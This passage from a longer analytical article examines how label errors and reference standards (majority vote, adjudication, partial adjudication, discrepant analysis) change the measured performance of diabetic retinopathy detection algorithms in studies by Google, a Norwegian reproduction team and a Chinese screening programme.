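Higher resolution accounted for 0.026 of the 0.034 gain measured against the majority grades, or about three-quarters. A team with only these labels would conclude that the other changes had added little. Against the adjudicated grades, those changes added 0.026 and resolution only 0.018. The choice of reference standard affected both the size of the total gain and which improvement looked most worthwhile.

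The newest version's improvement is clearer in the share of photograph pairs that the algorithm puts in the wrong order. Measured against the majority grades, this share fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, or by about a third. Measured against the adjudicated grades, it fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, or by about two-thirds.

The likely explanation is that the older versions missed some of the same disease as the majority vote. The 25 photographs that became referable in discussion make up 12% of all referable photographs by the adjudicated grades. If an algorithm ranked each of them above 85% of the non-referable photographs instead of 98%, its AUC on the adjudicated grades would be about 0.015 lower. Its AUC on the majority grades would not fall, because the 25 photographs are non-referable by those grades and low scores for them count as correct.

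The majority grades showed a larger gain from resolution than the adjudicated grades did, and a gain from the other changes less than a third as large. Random errors in the majority vote would have reduced every gain by about 7%, so this pattern is hard to explain unless the errors were related to what the algorithms could detect. But only 35 labels differ between the two standards, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for these AUCs, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the gain came from resolution and how much from the other changes.

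More labels changed at the lower threshold of mild or worse DR. The majority grade was healthy for 80 photographs with disease and diseased for 9 healthy ones. At this threshold, raising the resolution increased the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated grades, but by less than 0.01 on the majority grades. A microaneurysm that fills one pixel at the lower resolution covers almost seven at the higher one. An algorithm that begins to detect microaneurysms agrees more often with the adjudicated grades, but many of its new detections count as false alarms under the majority grades.

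On the adjudicated grades, resolution therefore looked far more important at the threshold for mild disease but less important at the other, so better labels do not always make an improvement look larger. The result for mild disease is more convincing because more labels changed and microaneurysms offer a clear explanation. Raising the resolution above about 450 by 450 pixels brought little further gain.

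### Narrower confidence intervals

Krause and colleagues also found that, in the experiments on mild or worse DR, adjudicated grades gave narrower 95% confidence intervals for the AUC than majority grades did. They show this in a graph and don't state the widths. They valued the narrower intervals for making it easier to tell whether a change to the algorithm was a real improvement.

The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping: they drew many random samples from the test photographs, with repeats allowed, and computed the AUC for each. A good algorithm gives a diseased photograph a high score, which can lower its AUC considerably if the majority vote called that photograph healthy. The number of such photographs differs between samples, so the AUC varies more. An AUC close to 1 also has less room to vary, which may account for part of the difference.

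These intervals account only for chance in the selection of test photographs, not for the possibility that another panel would have graded the same photographs differently.

### Whether the discussion made the grades more accurate

In the Google blog post *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause (2018) state that adjudication was more accurate than a majority vote. The study's comparison of the two cannot show this, because the adjudicated grades are themselves the standard for accuracy. The majority vote's sensitivity of 88.1% measures how much the discussion changed the grades, and some of the changes may have been for the worse. An independent check would need evidence other than the photographs, such as fluorescein angiography, in which a dye makes the retina's blood vessels stand out.

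The algorithm provides some indirect evidence that the panel's grades were accurate. It was trained mostly on other people's grades, and sharper images brought its scores much closer to the panel's judgement of who had mild disease. If the specialists had often imagined microaneurysms, higher resolution should not have made their grades so much easier to predict. But dust also becomes clearer at higher resolution, so the panel and the algorithm could both have classified some specks as disease.

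The specialists' own scores are probably too high, like those of the specialists in Singapore, because their first grades helped determine the final ones. In Google's study, whenever all three specialists gave the same first grade, all three counted as correct. Researchers call this problem incorporation bias. To avoid it, *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, withheld from its expert panel the results of nearly all the tests being evaluated.

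The study may have undercounted the specialists' shared misses. Their majority vote missed 11.9% of referable photographs, but it would have missed 13.3% if the three specialists had made their misses independently. The rate should have been even higher than 13.3%, because some lesions are hard for everyone to see, which makes specialists more likely to miss the same photographs. A plausible explanation is that when all three overlooked a lesion and called the eye healthy, they never discussed the photograph, so the study couldn't count it as a miss. The difference between 11.9% and 13.3% is only three photographs, though, so it could also be chance.

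Unlike voting, discussion lets a confident member sway the others. Specialist C's first grades were the closest to the final ones. C may have been the best grader or the most persuasive, and the published figures fit both explanations. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* hid its three panel members' diagnoses from one another to prevent group pressure, then used the majority diagnosis. With retinal photographs, that method would again let two graders who missed a real microaneurysm outvote the one who saw it.

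Discussion can also bring experts into agreement without making them more confident. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected degenerative brain disease. Discussion raised their average agreement from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence did not rise above its initial 85%. The sample was small, and disagreements about retinal photographs may be easier to settle because specialists can point to a lesion.

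Medical research offers little guidance on which method is better. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies from many fields and found no theory or practical advice on how best to run a panel. Only 29 of the studies reported how their panels handled disagreements.

### Would another panel have reached the same grades?

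Google later tested whether the result depends on who sits on the panel. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three retina specialists, one working in person and four remotely, that each adjudicated the same 499 photographs. Weighted kappa between the in-person panel and the remote ones ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. Personalities and group pressure would have differed from panel to panel, so they probably had a limited effect. But a habit that most retina specialists share, such as dismissing a certain kind of faint dot, would affect all five panels, so comparing them would not reveal it.

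Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the algorithm on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. A different panel of retina specialists, from Thailand, India and the United States, set the reference standard. The AUC for referable DR was 0.987, almost the same as before.

This second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers relied mainly on partial adjudication. The specialists reviewed the photographs on which the algorithm and the local grader disagreed about referable disease or its severity, and a random 5% of those on which the two agreed. For the rest, the agreed grade became the reference standard, so any mistake the algorithm and the local grader shared counted as correct.

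In the random sample, the specialists upheld the shared answer on referral 96.2% of the time. From this sample, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated that full adjudication would have lowered the algorithm's sensitivity from 96.8% to 86.2% and its specificity from 95.6% to 93.4%. Sensitivity fell so much because non-referable photographs vastly outnumber referable ones, so even a small share of overlooked disease among them adds many cases to the total that the algorithm should have found. The AUC of 0.987 does not include this correction.

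Google's original test did not have this flaw. Disagreement among the specialists decided which photographs they discussed, whatever the algorithm had answered.

### An algorithm tuned on the same kind of grades

Krause and colleagues used their 3,737 tuning photographs, adjudicated in the same way as the test set, to choose the network design, resolution and other settings, and to set the thresholds between grades. Choosing the version that agrees best with the panel may favour one that shares the panel's grading habits, which would give it an advantage on the test set. This advantage is probably smaller than if the network had trained directly on the adjudicated grades, because choosing settings gives it far less opportunity to learn how the specialists treat particular lesions.

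The researchers concluded that a small set of adjudicated grades allows substantial improvements. Their results don't isolate that effect, because the newest model differs from the earlier ones in many other ways, including training set size. To measure the benefit, they would have needed to tune an otherwise identical model on majority grades. The total gain is also slightly unclear, because the abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning* (2018), gives the starting AUC as 0.934, whereas the preprint gives 0.942.

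For macular oedema, the specialists counted hard exudates as referable within two disc diameters of the fovea in the tuning set, but within only one in the test set. The newest version found 75 of the 79 referable cases in the test set but raised 97 false alarms, compared with 17 for the ophthalmologists' majority. Some of those false alarms may be eyes with exudates between one and two disc diameters from the fovea, which the tuning rule would have counted as referable.

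The researchers set the DR thresholds for high sensitivity, which suits a screening tool. The newest version of the model missed 6 of the 210 referable photographs, a sensitivity of 97.1%, and its specificity was 92.3%. Of its 123 false positives, 75 were photographs with mild disease. Across all five grades, its grade differed from the panel's 257 times and was higher in 238 of those cases. Its weighted kappa of 0.84 equalled that of the best ophthalmologist.

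### The missing comparison with single grades

The study compares the algorithm's AUC against a majority vote of three specialists with its AUC against the grades they reached after discussion. Krause and colleagues did not publish an AUC against any one specialist's grades, so the drop from 0.952 to 0.942 for the oldest version can't be used to estimate how far a single grader's scores distort measured performance.

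A single specialist's grades would have contained more errors than the majority vote. Specialist B's first grades differed from the adjudicated ones on about 65 referral decisions, compared with 35 for the majority vote. We can't tell from these counts how much an algorithm's AUC would have changed, or in which direction, because that depends on whether the algorithm tended to misclassify the same photographs.

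The test would have required no extra grading, because the researchers already had each specialist's first grades and could have scored all three versions of the algorithm against A, B and C in turn.

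## A failed reproduction with single-graded public data

Google had tested the effect of single grades before the adjudication study, though not by comparing AUCs. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) introduced the algorithm that Krause and colleagues later improved, and measured how its score changed when the labels were based on fewer grades. Three researchers in Norway later rebuilt the algorithm using public photographs with one grade each. Their version scored much worse, and the single grades seemed the obvious cause.

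### Seven or eight grades for every test photograph

For the original algorithm, 54 US-licensed ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded 128,175 photographs from EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals. Each photograph received three to seven grades. For the two test sets, Google invited the ophthalmologists who had agreed most often with their own earlier grades. Eight of them graded every photograph in EyePACS-1 (8,788 gradable photographs), and seven graded every photograph in Messidor-2 (1,745 gradable photographs).

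A photograph counted as referable if at least half of the graders saw moderate or worse DR, referable macular oedema, or both. The algorithm's AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2.

Even these graders often disagreed about diseased eyes. In EyePACS-1, all eight agreed on only 19.6% of the referable photographs, compared with 85.6% of the non-referable ones. On average, 77.7% of the graders agreed on a referable photograph and 97.4% on a non-referable one, so any one grader's labels would have differed noticeably from the majority's.

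### What the 36% measures

Gulshan and colleagues ran two experiments in which they randomly removed grades. In the first, they removed grades from the training photographs, trained a new algorithm each time, and scored it on a tuning set that kept all its grades. Having more than one grade per training photograph did not improve the algorithm's performance.

The second experiment used the same algorithm but cut the grades in the tuning set from an average of 4.5 per photograph to one. Performance was 36% lower, which shows how much the noisier labels reduced the algorithm's score.

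The 36% is a relative drop in specificity at 97% sensitivity. The researchers set the threshold so that the algorithm found 97% of the photographs labelled referable, then divided its specificity with one grade by its specificity with all the grades. For example, a specificity of 93% with all the grades would fall to about 60% with one.

Specificity measured at a sensitivity as high as 97% is unusually vulnerable to label errors. Suppose that a grader correctly labels 77.7% of referable photographs and 97.4% of the others, in line with the average agreement on EyePACS-1. Among 10,000 photographs, 28% of them referable as in Google's development data, the grader labels about 2,370 as referable, of which 187 are not. A classifier that ranks every photograph correctly places the 2,183 truly referable ones above these 187, but they make up only 92% of the positive labels. To reach 97%, it must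 also flag 116 of the 187 mislabelled photographs. If those look like the other non-referable photographs, the threshold has to drop until the classifier flags 62% of all non-referable photographs.

The classifier's measured specificity would then be about 35% instead of 100%, while its AUC would fall only from 1 to 0.92. Google's 36% therefore can't be converted into a loss of AUC.

The training experiment is also limited because Google's single grades came from dozens of ophthalmologists, whose individual habits would partly cancel out over a large training set. If one person graded all the photographs, the algorithm could learn that person's habits, and it could also learn a habit shared by a whole team.

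### Rebuilding the algorithm in Norway

Google had not published its source code, so Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, wrote their own from the published description. They used the same network design and image size, and averaged the predictions of ten networks, as Google had done. They trained and tuned the networks on 57,146 Kaggle photographs and tested them on 8,790 others, which had the same share of referable cases as EyePACS-1. Because the Kaggle labels don't cover macular oedema, the networks learned to detect only moderate or worse DR.

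The table compares the two algorithms. Sensitivity and specificity are for the threshold that each team chose for high sensitivity.

| Test photographs | Algorithm | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EyePACS-1 | Google's | 0.991 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Kaggle EyePACS | Rebuilt | 0.951 | 90.6% | 84.7% |
| Messidor-2 | Google's | 0.990 | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Messidor-2 | Rebuilt | 0.853 | 81.8% | 71.2% |

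Voets and colleagues gave four possible explanations:

- Their photographs came from different sources and had one grade each.
- Google may have found better training settings for its data.
- The original study may contain errors.
- They may have misunderstood the method.

They said they could not tell which was responsible, and did not think their result invalidated Google's main findings.

Voets and colleagues support the first explanation by citing the 36% figure, which is in the original paper, and private communication with three of Google's researchers. They describe the 36% only as a decline in performance, which a reader could easily take to mean a decline in AUC. They correctly note that the number of grades mattered for the test labels and not for training.

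Later in the same paper, they discount the experiment because they read its two curves as results on training and test data, and attribute part of the gap between the curves to overfitting. But according to the original caption, both curves show performance on the tuning set. The curves differ in which photographs lost grades, so the gap isn't evidence of overfitting.

The Google researchers suggested three more reasons for the poor result on Messidor-2. The most important was that an algorithm trained only on the Kaggle photographs may overfit to the cameras and patients in that dataset, which in Google's experience could lower AUC by 10%. They also pointed out that the Norwegian team's Messidor-2 labels described each patient rather than each photograph, and that training Google's network to predict several conditions may have helped it slightly.

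### Competing labels for Messidor-2

Messidor-2 has no official DR grades, and researchers use at least three sets that others added later.

| Labels | Graders | What each label describes | Labelled referable |
|---|---|---|---:|
| University of Iowa | Three ophthalmologists, majority vote | A patient | 190 of 874 (21.7%) |
| Google, 2016 | Seven ophthalmologists, majority vote | A photograph | 254 of 1,745 (14.6%) |
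| Google, adjudicated | Three retina specialists, after discussion | A photograph | 457 of 1,744 (26.2%) |

Voets and colleagues used the Iowa labels for Messidor-2, which date from *Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues, 2013). They describe both their datasets as having one grade per image, which is misleading for Messidor-2. Quellec, Lamard and colleagues (2019), who used the same labels in *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, explain that each label is the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. The rebuilt algorithm did worse on Messidor-2 than on the other test set, so single-grader test labels can't explain the larger shortfall.

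Some of the Iowa labels are probably wrong too. Quellec and colleagues asked two more ophthalmologists to grade 20 patients whom their software had classified as referable but most of the Iowa graders had not. One judged all 20 to be referable and the other 17. The researchers chose these patients because of the disagreement, so the result doesn't show how many labels are wrong in the whole set.

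The two sets of Google labels differ even more. The seven ophthalmologists' most common grade was moderate or worse for 264 photographs, while the adjudicated grade was moderate or worse for 457, according to the counts in *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy*. At least 193 photographs, or 11% of the collection, therefore crossed the referral threshold. Discussion alone is unlikely to explain this, because it raised the number of referable cases only from 195 to 210 in Google's adjudication study on EyePACS photographs. The specialists who graded Messidor-2 probably saw fainter lesions than the ophthalmologists had, or applied a lower threshold.

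These counts limit the sensitivity Google's original algorithm could have on the adjudicated labels at a given threshold. At its high-specificity threshold, it flagged 242 Messidor-2 photographs and had a sensitivity of 87%. Even if all 242 were among the 457 adjudicated cases, its sensitivity would be 53%. At the high-sensitivity threshold, it flagged about 335, so its sensitivity would be at most 73% instead of 96%. Its AUC might fall much less, since a lower threshold could detect many of the missed cases.

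For *MAPLES-DR* (2024), retina specialists regraded 198 photographs from Messidor, the smaller collection that overlaps with Messidor-2. Their scale requires at least four haemorrhages for the second disease grade, while Messidor's requires one haemorrhage or five microaneurysms. Because of this difference, many photographs in Messidor's upper grades became mild. The specialists also found microaneurysms in half of the photographs that Messidor had graded healthy, which suggests that the original graders had overlooked lesions.

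### One label for two eyes

The Iowa label for a patient reflects the worse eye. Voets and colleagues appear to have applied it to each of the patient's two photographs, although their algorithm processed each photograph separately. If the left eye has moderate DR and the right eye is healthy, an algorithm that classifies the right eye as healthy is scored as having missed a case.

With 190 referable patients, this method labels 380 photographs as referable. A majority of seven ophthalmologists judged only 254 to be referable, so by their standard at least 126 of the 380 labels are wrong for the photograph, which can happen even if no grader makes a mistake.

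The AUC formula for random label errors gives a rough estimate of how much such errors could have lowered the measured AUC. Suppose the rebuilt algorithm ranked Messidor-2 photographs as well as it ranked the Kaggle ones, with a true AUC of 0.951. If it scored 83 of the 380 photographs labelled referable like ordinary non-referable ones, its measured AUC would be 0.853, the published result. If it scored all 126 that way, the AUC would be 0.80.

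Patient-level labels could therefore explain the whole difference between the two test sets. They probably explain less, because a patient's better eye often has some disease too, and the algorithm would rank it above most healthy eyes. The calculation also depends on which grades are right. By the adjudicated grades, 457 photographs are referable, but only 380 photographs have positive labels, so at least 77 referable photographs lack one.

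Unlike Google's standard, the Iowa standard also counts even one microaneurysm within one disc diameter of the fovea as a sign of referable macular oedema, according to Voets and colleagues. Their algorithm had learned from the Kaggle labels to classify an eye with only microaneurysms as mild and not referable. If any of those microaneurysms were that close to the fovea, the Iowa standard would count this classification as an error.

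### Others trained on the same Kaggle labels

Rakhlin (2017), *Diabetic Retinopathy detection through integration of Deep Learning classification framework*, posted online in 2018, also trained on the Kaggle photographs and used Iowa's reference standard for Messidor-2. It reached an AUC of 0.967, compared with the Norwegian team's 0.853. Errors in the Kaggle training labels and the Iowa labels therefore don't prevent a high score on Messidor-2.

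The two studies also differ in other ways. Rakhlin scored 874 patients rather than 1,748 photographs, which fits how the Iowa labels were made. Rakhlin also used photographs 540 pixels wide instead of 299, and a different network design. In training, Rakhlin counted mild DR as referable, while most studies start at moderate. This may have helped with the Iowa labels if they count some eyes with only microaneurysms as referable, though it should otherwise be a handicap on a test of referable disease.

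*An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach* provides a cleaner test. Its classifier learned from about 28,000 gradable Kaggle photographs, roughly half as many as the Norwegian team used, with the same single grades and the same definition of referable DR. It reached an AUC of 0.976 on Messidor-2, scored photograph by photograph against the adjudicated grades. This result suggests that the quality of the training labels matters much less than the paper implies when it cites the failed reproduction as a sign that label quality is decisive for high performance.

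Quellec and colleagues trained their software on photographs from a screening network around Paris, where a second ophthalmologist checked only about 5% of them. On Messidor-2 with the Iowa labels, the software reached an AUC of 0.988 when trained on 46,209 eyes and 0.989 when trained on 290,632. But the single grades came from seven certified ophthalmologists whose work the network checked every month, so the grades were probably better than Kaggle's. The photographs also came from French centres, like those in Messidor-2.

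Training on single grades may still hurt performance somewhat. When ten ophthalmologists regraded part of the Kaggle set, a classifier trained on the new majority labels did better at telling the five grades apart. Single grades seem to do less harm when the classifier only has to decide whether to refer a patient.

The explanation based on cameras and patients also looks weaker, because Rakhlin's classifier and the one in *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach* were trained only on Kaggle photographs and both scored higher on Messidor-2 than on Kaggle. The Norwegian team's training may have made their networks more sensitive to a change of camera, but training only on Kaggle photographs doesn't necessarily lower the score on Messidor-2.

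### Image settings

Technical choices can change the AUC by as much as the gap researchers are trying to explain. *Replication study* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2018), an earlier version of the Norwegian work, compared three ways of rescaling pixel brightness values. With the same labels, the AUC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 on Kaggle and from 0.75 to 0.80 on Messidor-2. The final version raised the best results to 0.951 on Kaggle and 0.853 on Messidor-2.

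Image size also affects performance. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading*, trained the same type of network on Finnish photographs. At 299 pixels, its AUC for moderate or worse DR was 0.970 on their own test set and 0.940 on Messidor. At 512 pixels, the figures were 0.979 and 0.966. Using the smaller images therefore lowered AUC by 0.009 on their own test set and by 0.026 on Messidor, whose photographs came from a source unfamiliar to the network.

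This could account for part of Rakhlin's advantage over the Norwegian team, but it can't explain the gap between the team's results and Google's, because Google's algorithm also used 299-pixel images. The Finnish labels were also easier to match than most because Sahlsten and colleagues left out photographs on which the graders disagreed.

### The smaller shortfall, on Kaggle

Single-grader test labels are a better explanation for the 0.04 gap in AUC between Google's result on EyePACS-1 and the Norwegian result on Kaggle. Random label errors reduce a true AUC of 0.991 to 0.951 when the share of positive labels that are wrong and the share of negative labels that are wrong add up to about 8%. That sum was 10% for Specialist B's first readings in Google's adjudication study. An algorithm as good as Google's could therefore have scored 0.951 on labels from one reasonably careful grader.

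Other teams' results fit this explanation. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach* lists eight classifiers trained and tested on Kaggle photographs, including its own, with AUCs from 0.920 to 0.957. The teams used different networks and settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to have lowered all eight AUCs. The paper's own classifier reached only 0.957, even after the researchers had removed ungradable photographs.

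Image quality, rather than label noise, could still explain the lower score on Kaggle. Rakhlin attributes that score to the mixed quality of Kaggle's photographs, since all those in Messidor-2 were gradable. Removing the unusable photographs from Kaggle doesn't make the rest as clear as Messidor-2's.

More recently, Behar reported an AUC of 0.99 on EyePACS for a classifier trained on five other datasets. If the test used the original single grades, a classifier can score much higher against them than the eight earlier ones did. But a specialist in that project regraded photographs that the classifier had got wrong, and using any of those new labels in the test could have raised the score.

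### Experiments that would separate the causes

The Norwegian team changed the photographs, the training labels, the test labels and some of the settings at once. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would need to change one at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the training labels | Retrain with adjudicated labels | Photographs, settings and test labels |
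| Errors in the Kaggle test labels | Adjudicate the test photographs and score again | The trained algorithm |
| Patient-level labels on Messidor-2 | Score each patient by the worse eye, then each photograph by its adjudicated grade | The trained algorithm |
| Different training photographs | Retrain on Google's photographs with one comparable grade each | Code, settings and test labels |
| Different settings | Retrain with other image sizes and brightness scaling | Photographs and all labels |

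Google could also run its original algorithm on the Kaggle test photographs. If it scored about 0.95 there too, the Norwegian team's training would not explain the shortfall on Kaggle. Adjudicating the grades for those photographs would then show whether the labels or the image quality caused it.

Testing the effect of patient-level labels would take the least work, because Voets and colleagues published their code and Google released its adjudicated Messidor-2 grades. If scoring the same algorithm by patient raised the AUC from 0.853 to about 0.95, most of the Messidor-2 shortfall would have come from applying one label to two eyes. If the AUC stayed near 0.85, the training photographs or settings would be the likelier cause.

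None of these studies scored one fixed algorithm on Messidor-2 against more than one set of labels. Behar's regrading project included Messidor-2, but the researchers retrained the classifier after each round, so its improvement doesn't show how the new labels alone would have changed the score.

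## When 1.2% of labels are wrong: a Chinese national screening programme

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, kept one algorithm fixed and corrected the labels used to score it. They used 736,083 photographs of 237,824 people from Lifeline Express, a national DR screening programme in China. That is about 400 times as many photographs as Google's specialists adjudicated. They estimated that 1.2% of the labels were wrong, and that correcting them raised the algorithm's measured sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%.

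There were too many photographs to regrade, so specialists rechecked only a sample of those on which the algorithm and the label disagreed. This method, called partial adjudication, saves a great deal of work but favours the algorithm.

### One reading for a negative, two for a positive

Lifeline Express took the photographs between 2014 and 2019, with several camera models and without eye drops to widen the pupils. Graders at five hospital centres read them. All held certificates from England's National Health Service and used its scale, which runs from R0 (no DR) through R1 and R2 (preproliferative) to R3 (proliferative, either active or static). Referable DR meant R2 or worse.

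One grader read each photograph. A second then read all those that the first had called referable, but only a random 15% of those that the first had called non-referable. If the two disagreed, a third decided. About 85% of the first grader's negative readings therefore had no second reading, so most of the 690,343 negative labels come from a single grader.

The recheck found about twice as many wrong labels among the positives as among the negatives, although there were 15 times as many negatives. The errors should have been concentrated among the negatives, because a healthy eye that the first grader wrongly referred always got a second look, while a missed case usually got none.

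### From four counts to a corrected score

The algorithm classified each photograph as referable or not. The table compares its answers with the graders' labels.

| | Label: referable | Label: non-referable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithm: referable | 36,401 | 57,886 | 94,287 |
| Algorithm: non-referable | 9,339 | 632,457 | 641,796 |
| Total | 45,740 | 690,343 | 736,083 |

The sensitivity is 36,401/45,740, or 79.6%, and the specificity is 632,457/690,343, or 91.6%. The paper's table gives different row totals, 98,127 and 666,055, but these add up to more than the number of photographs. The four counts reproduce all the published rates, so the row totals must be wrong.

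The algorithm's output differed from the label on 67,225 photographs. Two ophthalmologists regraded a sample of these without seeing the output or the label, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

- Of 880 photographs that the graders had labelled referable and the algorithm had cleared, the ophthalmologists judged 560 (63.6%) to be non-referable.
- Of 2,710 photographs that the graders had labelled non-referable and the algorithm had flagged, they judged 140 (5.2%) to be referable.

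Wang and colleagues applied these two rates to all the disagreements. This turned 5,943 of the 9,339 apparent misses (63.6%) into correct negatives and 2,990 of the 57,886 apparent false alarms (5.2%) into correct detections. Together these are 8,933 wrong labels, or 1.2% of all labels. The corrected counts are as follows.

| | Corrected label: referable | Corrected label: non-referable |
|---|---:|---:|
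| Algorithm: referable | 39,391 | 54,896 |
| Algorithm: non-referable | 3,396 | 638,400 |
| Total | 42,787 | 693,296 |

The sensitivity is now 39,391/42,787, or 92.1%, and the specificity is 638,400/693,296, also 92.1%. (The paper's abstract can mislead here. It gives 92.5% and 98.5% as if they were the corrected values, but they are the algorithm's earlier laboratory results. It also swaps the descriptions of the two samples.)

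Almost all of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 5,943 photographs that lost a referable label. That change alone would raise sensitivity to 91.5%. These photographs are 13% of those labelled referable but less than 1% of all photographs, so relabelling them hardly affects specificity.

The researchers also repeated the calculation per person instead of per photograph. Each person had about three photographs and counted as referable if any of them did. Correcting the labels raised sensitivity from 88.1% to 96.0% and specificity from 84.6% to 85.4%.

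Sampling error adds little uncertainty. The corrected sensitivity for photographs would be 91.3% at one end of the published confidence intervals for the error rates and 92.8% at the other. The larger uncertainties come from what the ophthalmologists counted as an error and from the photographs they didn't recheck.

### What misled the graders

Missed microaneurysms, the most common problem in Google's study, did not cause errors here, because an eye with only microaneurysms is far below the R2 threshold. For photographs wrongly labelled referable, Wang and colleagues list likely reasons only where the ophthalmologists found no DR. The most common was high myopia, or severe short-sightedness, which stretches the retina and changes its appearance. It accounted for 106 photographs (28.5%). Image artefacts accounted for 40, and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina,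 for 37.

Another 82 (22%) showed a retina that looked normal. It is hard to see how two graders could both mislabel such a photograph. Someone may have entered the wrong grade, or the second grader may have deferred to the first. The paper doesn't state whether the second grader could see the first grade.

The percentages in this list imply that about 372 of the 560 photographs whose positive labels the ophthalmologists overturned showed no DR. The other 188 or so presumably showed background disease that the graders rated as more severe than the ophthalmologists did. Some of these disagreements could come from the two groups drawing the line between R1 and R2 in different places. If the graders were right about all 188, the corrected sensitivity would be 88.0% instead of 92.1%.

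Laser scars were the sign that graders most often overlooked in the referable photographs they missed, with 56 cases (41.8%). Doctors use lasers to treat advanced DR, and this study counted an eye with laser scars as referable even if the disease was no longer active. Abnormal veins accounted for 25 cases, the twisted vessels called IRMA for 22, and new vessels for 14. Missing an old laser scar is probably less dangerous than missing new vessels, which could lead to blindness, because a patient with scars has already been under a specialist's care. Both errors count equally in the algorithm's score.

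### Why every correction favours the algorithm

Each photograph has only two possible labels, so when the algorithm and the label disagree, overturning the label always makes it match the algorithm's answer. An apparent miss can become a correct negative, and an apparent false alarm can become a correct detection. No result counted as correct can become an error, because photographs on which the two agreed are never rechecked. Sensitivity and specificity must therefore each rise or stay the same, whoever does the rechecking.

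Even random decisions would have raised the algorithm's measured sensitivity and specificity. If the ophthalmologists had tossed a coin for every disputed photograph in Lifeline Express, half of the 9,339 apparent misses and half of the 57,886 apparent false alarms would have become correct answers. Sensitivity would have risen to 93.3% and specificity to 95.7%, both higher than after the real adjudication.

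Evidence that the labels were bad therefore has to come from the ophthalmologists' judgments, not from the rise in the score. The ophthalmologists clearly weren't guessing, since they upheld the graders on 95% of the disputed photographs that the algorithm had flagged. Applied to the whole dataset, their decisions make the human label right in about 58,300 of the 67,225 disagreements, or 87%.

Errors that the algorithm and the graders share also stay in the labels and count as correct answers, as they did in the Thai screening study.

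The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a small worked example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In it, 220 people take both a new test and an older, imperfect one, and the best available method then determines who really has the condition.

| New test | Older test | People | Of whom have the condition |
|---|---|---:|---:|
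| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 people with the condition, a true sensitivity of 86.3%. Scored against the older test, it finds 40 of 44, or 90.9%. Suppose researchers recheck only the nine disagreements and learn that the new test was right about all five people in the second row and three of the four in the third. After they correct those eight results, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 people, a sensitivity of 97.8%, and its specificity appears to be 100%.

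All nine rechecks were correct, but they moved the estimate further from the truth. Both tests missed the same six people (last row), so they were never rechecked. If disagreements are rechecked without error, the resulting sensitivity and specificity are never lower than the true values, and they are higher whenever the two tests share errors.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Researchers who evaluate laboratory tests call this method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and they argued about it long before anyone applied it to retinal software. The dispute began with tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. The standard test was culture, which means growing the bacterium from a patient's specimen. Culture rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Tests that copy the bacterium's DNA arrived in the 1990s and were positive for many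 patients whose cultures were negative. Researchers scored the new tests against culture, so the better tests appeared to give false positives.

Researchers therefore ran a further test on those specimens and reclassified the patient as infected if that test was positive. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this made the measured sensitivity and specificity too high, and would do so even if the further test were perfect. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996), in *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*, discussed the question in the same journal, *The Lancet*, later that year.

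Green, Black and Johnson (1998) gave a more detailed reply in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, comparing the bias of discrepant analysis with that of trusting culture alone, the practical alternative. Discrepant analysis had a small bias for specificity, generally smaller than culture's. They could not give the same assurance for sensitivity, because the result depended critically on whether culture's specificity was perfect or slightly lower.

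The reason is that, in the procedure examined, laboratories retested only specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people are infected and culture has a specificity of 99%. Nine or ten healthy people then have a positive culture. The new test correctly calls most of them negative, nobody retests them, and they count as infections that it missed. This lowers measured sensitivity, while infections that both tests miss raise it, and the two effects needn't cancel. Lifeline Express avoids the downward bias because its ophthalmologists rechecked disagreements of both kinds. Only the upward bias remains, apart from any mistakes the ophthalmologists made.

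Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the accuracy of the tests. The FDA rejects the method. It states in its guidance that rechecking disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much, and that researchers should not use the results to revise the original table. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a more recent paper on standards for laboratory evidence, also lists discrepant testing as one way bias enters a study.

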